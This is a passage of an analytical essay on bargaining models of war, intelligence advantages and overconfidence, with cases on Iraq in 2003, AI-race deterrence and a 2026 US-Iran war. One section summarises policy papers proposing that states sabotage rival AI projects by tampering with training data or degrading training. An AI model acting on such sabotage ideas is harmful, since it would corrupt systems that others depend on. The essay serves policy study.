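War is worth 5 to the leader, so the two states together get 7.5 from war out of a possible 10. A permanent split of 0.70 and 0.30 would give them 7 and 3. The leader would sign such a treaty today, but it would gain by breaking it in the next period. Both states in this example already have full information, so better information would not remove that incentive.

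The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. If the leader's chance of winning rose from 0.6 to 0.9 over four periods, by 0.075 each time, it could avoid war by giving the rival 0.925 of the first prize, 0.85 of the second, 0.775 of the third and 0.25 of the fourth. Those shares are worth 2.5 to the rival today, the same as war. When the whole rise comes at once, the leader has only one prize to offer.

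All this assumes that the leader makes every later offer. If the rival made them, it could keep 0.20 in each later period, and peace would be worth 2.8 to it, slightly more than war. In Powell's version, the declining state makes the offers, but war destroys a fixed fraction of the prize. If that fraction is 15%, the declining state still fights, because war is worth 3.4 to it and peace about 3.1.

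Debs points out that Powell's condition for war is also easier to meet when the rising state starts weak. In the example, a leader that starts at 0.60 can rise to 0.68 in one period without provoking an attack, while one that starts at 0.30 can rise only to 0.35. A militarily weak state about to gain a large information edge may therefore be in the most danger of attack.

Powell also thinks hidden information is the wrong explanation for some wars. In the ultimatum game, a state that learns exactly what its opponent wants always prefers to concede it. But Britain became more willing to fight as it learned more about Hitler. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote of Hitler's ambitions in the east, "I don't see any way of accommodating him." Hidden information also explains long civil wars poorly, since after a few years each side usually has a fair idea of what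 the other can do. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years.

### When the information edge is itself the shift in power

In the earlier example of a missile launcher with two hiding places, the leader wins 60% of the time if it guesses the site and 70% if it knows the site. Suppose the rival learns that the leader can track the launcher from the next period on. Peace is then worth at most 2.35 to the rival, while war today is worth 2.5. The rival therefore has reason to strike before the tracking system works, unless it can find a better way to hide the launcher.

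A rival has reason to strike first if it expects the leader to gain intelligence that would help the leader win a war. It has no such reason if it expects the leader to discover only the rival's cost of war, because even a fully informed leader would offer it a settlement worth as much as it expects from fighting.

The leader faces the reverse problem when it expects to lose its access to the rival's command networks. Suppose breaking into them has raised its chance of winning to 0.9, but the rival will replace the networks next period and bring the chance back to 0.6. War today is worth 8 to the leader. Even if the rival gave up all of today's prize, the leader could get only 0.75 in each later period, for a total of 7.75. The leader therefore does better to attack while it still has access, even if the rival knows about the access.

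Powell also treats any advantage from striking first as a shift in power, because a state that chooses to bargain gives its opponent the chance to strike. With combined war costs of 0.25, no settlement can make both sides prefer peace if the leader's chance of winning is more than 0.25 higher when it attacks than when the rival does. Target coordinates that go out of date once fighting starts could create such a gap.

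Better forecasts of the balance of power can also cause wars. *Peaceful Uncertainty* drops the usual assumption that states know what power shifts are coming and has them estimate the shifts from past and present capabilities. With this uncertainty, commitment problems still cause war, but less often than the standard models predict.

Suppose the leader's chance of winning will either jump to 0.9 or stay at 0.6, and nobody knows which. The rival fights if it puts the probability of a jump above one third. If the probability is one in four, a rival without a forecast stays at peace, while a rival with a perfect forecast fights in the quarter of cases where the jump is coming. If the probability is one in two, a rival without a forecast always fights, while a rival with a perfect forecast fights only half the time. As with other intelligence, the effect of a forecast depends on what the state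 would have done without it. The same applies to a leader that foresees its own decline.

### Preventive attack in a race for advanced AI

Some writers on AI expect a shift of this kind if one state builds far more capable systems than anyone else. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that other states would disable such a project before it gave its owner a monopoly. They would begin with espionage to learn what to target. Then insiders could tamper with the training data, or hackers could quietly degrade the training. If that failed, states could attack data centres' cooling systems or power plants and, as a last resort, threaten wider hostilities. The paper calls this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and considers it the default.

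The threat of sabotage keeps the peace only if states can see each other's AI projects. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that security would have to be tight enough to stop terrorists and criminals from getting AI systems, yet loose enough for rival governments to watch and interfere. Visibility is probably high while training a leading system takes many thousands of advanced chips, but that could change. A one-sided information advantage would also destabilize the arrangement, because a rival that could not follow the leader's progress might attack too early or more than necessary.

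*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) warns that a state might try a limited attack, perhaps with cyber, conventional or even tactical nuclear weapons, believing it could keep the war small. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, breaks the argument for deterrence into three claims, each of which critics have challenged. The claims are that China would expect a near-total loss of power if the United States alone built superintelligence, that China would act on that expectation, and that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. If only the third claim is wrong, the result is the war that deterrence was meant to prevent.

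Burdette and Demelash (2025), by contrast, examine three scenarios in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* and judge the probability of war to be low. They think a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly than to stop someone else from getting one. This fits the bargaining model if the state with the monopoly expects its lead to keep its losses in a war low.

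*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction if they have no concrete evidence of it. But that dismissal would help keep the peace only until the evidence arrived. According to the paper, states would be most likely to risk nuclear war if they could plainly see the other side's AI rapidly improving itself.

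The leader could also try to reassure its rival. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) argues that adversaries may need only somewhat more confidence that the leader would not trample them. In the first example, a promise of 0.30 in every later period prevents war if the rival thinks there is at least a 56% chance that the leader will keep it. But a rival that cannot tell what the leader intends has little reason for such confidence. Mazarr combines restraint and assurance with resilience in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Resilience could help even if the rival distrusts every promise, because a state that can withstand more has less to fear from falling behind.

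### Wars over arming that nobody can see

In Powell's model, states don't choose the shifts in power, which happen as when one economy outgrows another. Debs and Monteiro argue in *Known Unknowns* (2014) that most large and rapid shifts come from military programmes, which a state can choose not to start. If its opponent can see that decision, the threat of preventive war deters the state from starting a programme. If the opponent can't see it, the state may arm in secret and present the weapons as a fait accompli. Knowing this, the opponent may attack without conclusive evidence that the state is arming.

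Suppose the rival has one chance to start a weapons programme, which costs 0.63 and would cut the leader's chance of winning from 0.60 to 0.25 from the next period on. A leader that detects the programme prefers to attack at once. One that detects nothing can attack or demand its usual 0.75. If the leader has at least an 80% chance of detecting the programme, the rival doesn't arm and there is no war. If the leader cannot detect the programme, the rival arms 79% of the time and the leader attacks 80% of the time. About one in five of those attacks is against a rival that has not armed.

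Here better intelligence, even if imperfect, prevents war by deterring the rival from arming. A leader with an information edge therefore has an interest in letting the rival know that it would be caught arming.

### Iraq in 2003

The United States invaded Iraq in March 2003 to end weapons programmes that Iraq had suspended by 1996. Debs and Monteiro (2013), in *What Caused the Iraq War?*, explain the invasion as a preventive war under uncertainty. Given its military superiority, the United States expected to lose little in a war, and Iraqi weapons of mass destruction would have greatly reduced that superiority. The attacks of 11 September 2001 made officials less confident that they would detect a threat in time. North Korea and Iran could have done more harm to the United States and its allies than Iraq could, which helps explain why the United States targeted Iraq.

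The political scientist David Lake disagrees in *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory* (2010). He accepts that Iraq could not credibly promise to stay disarmed, but thinks that hidden information was not an important obstacle to a deal. In his view, both governments deluded themselves. The Bush administration was convinced that Saddam Hussein was uniquely evil, and Saddam could not signal clearly to Washington because he also had other audiences to worry about. Lake adds that bargaining theory ignores the cost of governing a country after a war, and he calls for a theory that takes account of how leaders actually form beliefs.

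In a later exchange, Lake argued that everyone in the administration was sure Iraq was developing weapons, so uncertainty could not explain the decision. Debs and Monteiro replied that officials were not certain Saddam was arming but could not rule it out. In the numerical example, both positions lead to the same choice, because the leader attacks whenever it puts the chance of arming above 79%. The positions differ on whether better intelligence would have helped, because an uncertain government would use it, but one that had deluded itself might explain it away.

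Butt (2019) raises a more basic objection. The administration's public case for war rested mainly on the weapons, but that does not show that they were its motive. If they were not the motive, neither side of this debate has explained the invasion.

### Why Iraq did not simply open its doors

Letting inspectors go anywhere could in principle have resolved uncertainty about Iraq's weapons, but Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that Iraq refused because inspectors would also have learned how to overthrow the regime. The office that had hidden Iraq's weapons programmes was also in charge of Saddam's personal security, and he lived in palaces large enough to hide a weapons programme. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact coup plotters, while the United States was covertly trying to overthrow Saddam. In captured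 recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether granting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. American officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had weapons to hide.

In the arming example, suppose inspectors would catch the rival often enough to deter it, but would also learn enough to raise the leader's chance of winning from 0.60 to 0.70. The leader could then demand 0.85 instead of 0.75. The rival would keep only 1.5 in total, but can expect 2.5 if it refuses inspection and risks war. It therefore refuses even if it has no weapons. The leader would be better off if it could credibly promise not to use what the inspectors learned, but it has no way to make the rival believe such a promise.

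Coe and Vaynman use this trade-off to correct Debs and Monteiro's account. They argue that arming is not inherently hard to observe, so secrecy about it causes war only when the inspecting side cannot credibly promise not to exploit what it sees. They conclude that without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted inspections and there would have been no war. That conclusion assumes that Washington mainly wanted to end Iraq's weapons programmes, which Butt doubts.

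The same trade-off appears in other negotiations. In the early 1930s Britain opposed inspections of its forces partly because they would have shown how low its stocks of war material had fallen. In the 1980s the United States proposed inspections of Soviet missile facilities at any time and place, then realised it could not accept such visits itself. The two sides eventually agreed on narrower inspections. At one factory, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of the others.

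A leader with good intelligence can sometimes avoid the trade-off by checking a deal without the rival's help. Coe and Vaynman credit satellites with making the SALT I agreement of 1972 possible after similar talks had failed in 1964. They explain the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s in the same way, since spies and newspapers could easily detect a battleship under construction. However, Japan's overweight cruisers showed that this kind of monitoring was better for counting ships than for checking their weight. Coe and Vaynman expect limits to be hardest to check on small capabilities that look like civilian ones, so limits on AI software are likely to be even harder to check.

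### Whether yielding invites new demands

A rival may also refuse a demand because accepting it would reveal weakness and invite more demands. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Sechser's "Goliath's curse" applies it to strong states that make demands of weak ones, which fight to build a reputation for toughness. As Debs describes the model, the two states play the ultimatum game twice, and the weaker state believes a second round is more likely than the stronger one does. This disagreement and the likelihood of war both increase with the imbalance of power. Debs objects that the model gives no good reason for the disagreement, and that a strong state with commitments around the world should care more about its reputation than a weak state does.

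Debs finds that without the disagreement the ratchet effect does not raise the risk of war, because the weak state asks for compensation in advance. Suppose a leader and rival face two disputes in a row, and a war settles only the dispute in which it occurs. A high-cost rival that gives in to the first demand will keep 0.15 in the second dispute. If it fights instead, the leader will mistake it for a low-cost one and leave it 0.35. After discounting, fighting is worth an extra 0.18 today, so the rival will accept a first demand of at most 0.67 instead of 0.85.

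The leader gets the 0.18 back in the second dispute, when it can ask for 0.85 instead of 0.65. It therefore risks war with a low-cost rival under the same condition as before, which is that the chance of facing a high-cost rival is above 3/7.

If the leader already knows the rival's cost, and the rival knows this, the rival reveals nothing by yielding, and this form of the ratchet effect disappears. The leader demands 0.85 both times, and the high-cost rival accepts because it has no reputation to protect. There is no war, but the rival's total payoff falls from 0.465 to 0.285 because it no longer gets a larger first share in return for revealing its weakness. If the leader keeps its knowledge secret, the rival still resists to protect its reputation, and the leader has to limit its first demand to 0.67. The rival may also fight to impress other states that don't know its cost.

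Better information doesn't solve the commitment problem that arises when a concession changes the balance of power. Powell discusses a model by Fearon in which territory makes its owner stronger, so each concession leads to further demands. As long as small concessions change the balance only slightly, the weaker side keeps giving way and never fights. But it may fight over a mountain pass or a ridge whose loss would suddenly weaken it. The Finns had a similar fear about the islands Stalin wanted in 1939, and would have had it even if he had known exactly what they would accept.

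Giving up weapons can have the same effect. After the invasion of Iraq, Muammar Gaddafi agreed to abandon Libya's nuclear programme to end the country's isolation. In 2011 rebels supported by NATO overthrew and killed him. In 2018 John Bolton, the American national security adviser, held up Libya as a model for North Korea. Debs observes that Kim Jong Un had reason to be sceptical.

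## Overconfidence in superior intelligence

Even when a leader has judged a rival correctly, the rival may fight because it fears later demands. A leader can also cause a war by trusting its own judgement too much, and good intelligence may encourage that overconfidence.

A forecaster is overconfident when it is more certain than its accuracy warrants. If it is well calibrated, about 90% of the statements it considers 90% likely will turn out to be true. If only 60% do, it is overconfident. Even a well-calibrated forecaster makes honest errors, because about one in ten of these statements will be false.

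A gamble can also fail without overconfidence. In the two-type example, a leader that puts the chance of a high-cost rival at 60% does best to demand 0.85, although it knows that this carries a 40% chance of war. If war follows, the leader was unlucky but did not misjudge the odds.

### A leader that overrates its source

In the earlier case where 30% of rivals had the high cost, a source that was right 80% of the time was worth following despite a 14% risk of war, but one that was right only 60% of the time was not. If the source is right 60% of the time but the leader believes the figure is 80%, the leader demands 0.85 whenever the source reports a high-cost rival. War then follows in 28% of all cases, twice as often as the leader expects, and the leader's average payoff is 0.644, slightly less than the 0.65 it would get with no source. A leader that considered the source infallible would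 make the same demands and face the same 28% risk, but would believe it had ruled out war.

Overconfidence does not always change a leader's demands. If half of all rivals had the high cost, the 60% source would be worth following. A leader that overrated it would then make the same demands as one that did not, but would be more surprised by the wars that followed.

### How well officials judge their own certainty

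Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, measured calibration among national security officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. About 1,900 of them estimated the chances that statements about the present or future world were true, giving more than 60,000 answers. According to Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025), the statements they thought 90% likely were true only about 60% of the time.

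An error of that size matters most when war would be costly for the leader. Suppose the leader's cost of war is 0.30 instead of 0.10, so war is worth only 0.30 to it. The leader should then risk demanding 0.85 only if the chance that the rival has high costs is above 64%. A leader that is 90% sure the rival has high costs makes the demand and expects war one time in ten. If the true chance is 60%, war comes four times in ten, and the leader would have done better to demand 0.65.

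The officials also tended to believe false statements. Friedman tested this by reversing the wording of some questions. For example, half estimated the chance that the Islamic State had killed more civilians than Boko Haram since 2010, and the other half estimated the chance of the reverse. Without a bias, the two groups' average answers should add up to about 100%, but officials leaned towards accepting whichever statement they saw. A government that asks its advisers how likely a rival is to give in may therefore get a more hopeful answer than one that asks how likely the rival is to fight.

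Two minutes of training, in which officials saw data on how overconfident people usually are, substantially improved their answers. The survey can't show whether the improvement would last until a crisis. It also tested individuals, whereas many people contribute to an intelligence assessment, and a group might correct its members' overconfidence or reinforce it.

### Trust in advice from machines

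Automation bias is psychologists' term for deferring to a machine when one should question it. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested for it in a preregistered experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries completed an identification task in a security setting. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust the machine. Those who knew a little about AI tended to trust it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. If the same is true of governments, a minister who uses AI every day without knowing how it fails may judge its advice less well than one who avoids it.

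Soldiers may be less prone to automation bias than the public. In May 2025, researchers gave 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point a theoretical military task with help from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and compared their decisions with those of 702 members of the public. Michael Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the study suggests training could reduce automation bias, but that cadets' training is probably not representative of the military as a whole. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn that the bias can cause even knowledgeable users to make obvious errors, drawing on cases that include Army and Navy air defence incidents.

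These tasks have a right answer that the user can often check soon afterwards, but a government that asks an AI system whether a rival will give in may learn the answer only when the war starts. People can also make the opposite mistake and keep distrusting a system after it has become more accurate than they are.

### Whether AI would add false certainty or correct it

Several articles in the journal *Cambridge Forum on AI* consider what would happen if governments used AI to help decide whether to go to war. *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom* (Renic, 2026) starts from the principle in just war theory that a state should not fight without a reasonable prospect of success. Governments have habitually overestimated their chances of winning, underestimated the cost, and gone to war out of revenge, fear or frustration. AI seems better suited to judging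 the prospect of success, because it has no grievances and could weigh far more data.

Renic nevertheless expects AI to make these judgements worse. Its training data may be biased, it can invent facts, and its mistakes may be harder to find than a human adviser's. It can count tanks and compare budgets, but will, morale and luck also decide wars. Officials who are given a precise number may forget what it leaves out. In Vietnam, American officials relied on statistics such as enemy body counts and underestimated how long their opponents would keep fighting.

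Renic also fears that a forecast of victory will keep governments from asking what they want victory to achieve. A good model in 2011 would surely have predicted that NATO would defeat Gaddafi's forces in Libya. That correct forecast wouldn't have helped NATO governments decide what to do about the collapse of the Libyan state.

The Vietnam example shows that people can draw false certainty from numbers, but in that case they did so without AI. Forecasters can still put a probability on success when the outcome depends partly on will and luck, and a well-calibrated model would account for these factors by making that probability less extreme.

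Such a model could correct human optimism without knowing anything special about the rival. In the example with the 60% source, a model that always put the chance of a high-cost rival at 30% would be perfectly calibrated. A leader who believed the model instead of the source would demand 0.65, and there would be no war. Researchers can also check a model's calibration on thousands of questions, whereas a president makes only a few decisions about war. But a model that is well calibrated on ordinary questions might not be on rare crises, and the president would also have to act on its forecasts. Before the 2026 war with Iran, human analysts gave the American government a pessimistic and largely correct forecast, and the government attacked anyway.

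### What governments expected from the war with Iran

The United States and Israel bombed Iran in June 2025, when the United States struck its nuclear facilities and Iran's response was limited. They attacked again on 28 February 2026. The fullest account of that second decision is a New York Times report based on anonymous interviews, published in The Irish Times as *Netanyahu persuaded, Vance raised concerns* (2026).

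On 11 February, Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu presented the case for war to President Donald Trump in the White House Situation Room. American intelligence officials assessed it overnight. They thought the United States could kill Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, and cripple Iran's ability to threaten its neighbours, but they considered an uprising and a new secular government unrealistic. CIA director John Ratcliffe called the Israeli scenarios for regime change "farcical."

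| Question | Israeli presentation | American advice | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could strikes kill Iran's top officials? | Yes | Yes | The first strikes killed Khamenei and an estimated 40 officials |
| Could they end Iran's ability to threaten its neighbours? | Yes, with its missile programme destroyed in weeks | Yes | Iran was still striking its neighbours in July |
| Would Iranians overthrow the government? | Bombing and covert help could bring this about | Not a realistic aim | No mass uprising; Khamenei's son succeeded him |
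| Would Iran close the Strait of Hormuz? | It would be too weak | A serious risk | It closed the strait to its adversaries' ships |

Two other assessments also expected the Iranian system to survive. According to Banco, a Reuters reporter, the CIA thought that hardliners from the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's most powerful military force, could replace Khamenei, though this was only one of several scenarios. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Intel report warns large-scale war ‘unlikely’ to oust Iran’s regime* (2026) describes a classified report that the National Intelligence Council finished about a week before the war. The council, which speaks for all the American intelligence agencies, expected the clerics and generals to follow their continuity plans after either a narrow attack on Iran's leadership or a broader campaign. It apparently did not examine an invasion or a Kurdish rebellion. Price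 and Jalonick (2026), in *U.S. intel assessment*, confirmed the main finding with two sources of their own.

Trump said that regime change would be "their problem" and based his decision on the two aims that his analysts considered achievable. But he seems to have expected a very quick war. When General Dan Caine, his top military adviser, warned that Iran might block the strait, Trump assumed it would capitulate first. According to DW, his envoy Steve Witkoff told Fox News in late February that Trump was curious why Iran had not already capitulated under pressure from the American naval build-up.

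Outside experts made mistakes too. Ewers and Tabatabai, in *How the Iran War Confirmed, Contradicted, and Complicated U.S. Policy*, write that American analysts correctly expected the government in Tehran to survive and Iran to use the strait as a weapon. But the analysts also expected Iran's allied militias to do much more in the first weeks than they did. They expected Iran to attack only the Gulf states that worked closely with the United States, but it fired missiles or drones at all six Gulf states on the first day. They also thought Iran would close the strait only as a last resort, because closing it would stop Iran's own oil exports. Iran kept exporting by letting its own cargo and some friendly ships through and charging others a toll.

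### The part AI played

Most known uses of AI in the war were for finding and attacking targets. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, describes Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, radar signals and intercepted communications. With Anthropic's Claude model built in, it could list targets, rank them by importance and draw up new lists after each strike. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that it helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as they could have struck before they had it. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days.

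None of these accounts describes an AI forecast of whether Iran would give in, so the war is poor evidence for or against Renic's warning about AI advice on going to war. But it shows that a state can use AI to destroy targets much faster without getting any better at predicting its rival's response.

Faster targeting can also cause automation bias, because officers have less time to check each target. On the first day, an American missile hit a girls' school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. According to Central Command's preliminary assessment, American maps did not show that the building, once part of a military base, had long been a school. Officials blamed human error rather than new technology, but it remains unclear whether AI played a part.

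### How matters stand

Fighting and talks have alternated since the first ceasefire in April. *Fighting While Talking* (Curlee and Tabatabai 2026) describes the memorandum that the two governments signed on 17 June as a schedule for a settlement rather than a settlement. It left the nuclear programme and future control of the strait for later talks. Iran attacked more tankers, the United States struck about 90 targets in one night, and Trump declared the ceasefire over on 8 July. Traffic through the strait fell to 13 ships a day, from about 110 before the war.

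In September, negotiators discussed a deal in stages, in which Iran would reopen the Strait of Hormuz and the United States would lift its blockade of Iranian shipping. According to MarineLink's *US, Iran Explore Phased Deal to Reopen Hormuz, End Blockade* (2026), neither side wanted to give up its leverage first. On 4 December, CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war* reported that the country's top security official had called Iran's seven conditions for reopening the strait non-negotiable. American forces had turned back or redirected at least 163 vessels under the blockade, and had escorted more than 4,000 commercial ships out of the Gulf in recent months. Trump argued that the blockade made both a deal and new American strikes unnecessary, but said it would "make sense" for Israel to resume its strikes.

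### Why the expected capitulation did not come

One explanation is that Washington misjudged Iran's resolve, which is much harder to observe than its missile launchers. Dartmouth's *Iran and the chimera of capitulation* (2026), a commentary written just before the war, argued that Trump and Witkoff expected weaker parties to give in, as in a property deal, and overlooked ideology and national pride. Trump had also seen how little Iran did after the June 2025 strikes. But those strikes threatened its nuclear facilities, whereas a war that began by killing the supreme leader threatened the whole system of government.

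The cost of war in the model is relative to what is at stake, which explains why the earlier response was a poor guide. Suppose war would do Iran the same damage in both cases, but Iran values its system of government five times as much as its nuclear facilities. A cost of 0.25 when only the facilities are at stake then becomes 0.05 when the system is at stake, and the most Iran will concede falls from 0.85 to 0.65. An observer who estimated Iran's resolve correctly in 2025 could therefore have badly underestimated it in 2026.

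Chatham House's *The wishful thinking behind the war with Iran* (2026) goes further and says that Iran's restraint in 2024 and 2025 was a deliberate strategy that let it keep options in reserve while it studied American and Israeli missile defences. That is easier to say in hindsight, and Iran might also have been reluctant to escalate until the 2026 attack left it with less to lose.

Another explanation is that the president overrode his analysts. According to RUSI's *Missing Intelligence*, the intelligence behind the first strikes was excellent, but intelligence had little influence on the decision to go to war. The paper attributes Trump's optimism partly to the American raid of 3 January that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, with no American deaths. This explanation fits the record on regime change and the strait, but there are reasons for caution. The White House did not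 say whether Trump had seen the National Intelligence Council's report. Officials whose warnings came true also have more reason to talk to reporters than those whose warnings did not. And the analysts themselves thought that crippling Iran's power to threaten its neighbours was achievable, which has proved much harder than killing its leaders. RUSI cites reports that Iran could still field up to 70% of its pre-war mobile launchers.

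Unclear demands may also have made a settlement harder. In the ultimatum game, the rival knows exactly what it has to concede. American officials spoke at different times about Iran's nuclear programme, its missiles and a change of government, and a week into the war Trump called for unconditional surrender. A government that suspects its enemy wants to destroy it has little to gain from lesser concessions. Unclear demands explain the war's length better than its outbreak, though, because at least one proposal before the war was specific. American negotiators offered Iran free nuclear fuel for the life of its programme, to test whether it wanted enrichment only for energy, and Iran refused.

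The commitment problem can explain the timing of the attack, even if Washington had judged Iran's resolve correctly. Netanyahu argued for preventive war on the grounds that attacking later would be harder and more dangerous, because Iran would build more missiles and make its nuclear programme harder to attack. This argument was stronger for the missiles than for a nuclear weapon. Everyone at the meeting understood that Iran could add missiles and drones faster and more cheaply than the United States could add interceptors. But American intelligence agencies thought Iran would need until 2035 to develop a usable intercontinental missile, and officials questioned claims that it was about to build a nuclear weapon.

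Iran had reason to doubt American promises as well. Trump had left the previous nuclear agreement in 2018, and the attack of February 2026 came while the two governments were still negotiating. The same doubts may be keeping the war going. Curlee and Tabatabai draw on Fearon to describe the strikes as a way for each side to learn how much the other will endure. After nine months, each side must know much more about this than it did in February, yet they still have no settlement. This fits Powell's argument that hidden information is a poor explanation for long wars. But Iran's allies, including Hezbollah in Lebanon, and Israel can also restart the fighting when Washington and Tehran are close to a deal.

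The intelligence advantage affected when the war began. In the last days of February, the United States and Israel learned that Khamenei would meet other senior officials above ground in daylight. They could not use this intelligence as leverage, because Khamenei would have stayed away if they had revealed it, and it would lose its value within days. It gave Trump a reason to stop negotiating at once, just after his envoys had told him that a deal might be possible but would take months. The intelligence probably did not cause the war, since several advisers said that Trump had effectively decided on it weeks earlier.

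Misjudged resolve and ignored advice therefore best explain why the war surprised the people who started it. The fear that Iran would be harder to attack later better explains why they started it. More accurate forecasts of Iran's response might not have removed that fear.

### Whether one war can prove overconfidence

Nobody has published the odds that Trump gave to a quick Iranian surrender. If he thought it 60% likely and considered the gamble worthwhile, he may have been unlucky or reckless without being overconfident. When the commentator Tucker Carlson asked him before the war how he knew things would be all right, he replied, "Because it always is." He was trying to reassure a worried friend, so the reply may overstate his confidence.

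A government's preparations are better evidence of what it expected than its statements, because a government that knows it is taking a gamble prepares for failure. RUSI points out that an administration that expected heavy retaliation would probably have moved more missile defences to the Gulf states beforehand. One that expected trouble in the strait might have attacked Iran's small boats before its larger warships. Trump's final meeting also left out the secretaries of the treasury and energy, who would have to deal with the largest disruption to oil supplies in history. These choices suggest that the administration gave too little weight to outcomes its own advisers had described. Secrecy may also explain some of them, since the White House kept the group small to prevent leaks, and visible preparations could have warned Iran.

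The war shows that a state can know where its rival's ruler will be on a given morning and still misjudge what the rival's government will do next, though one war can't show how often this happens. Even a president whose confidence was always justified would sometimes fight a war he had thought unlikely, and those wars are studied far more than the crises that went as planned. A fair test of Trump's calibration would also include the Venezuelan raid, in which his confidence in American forces proved justified.
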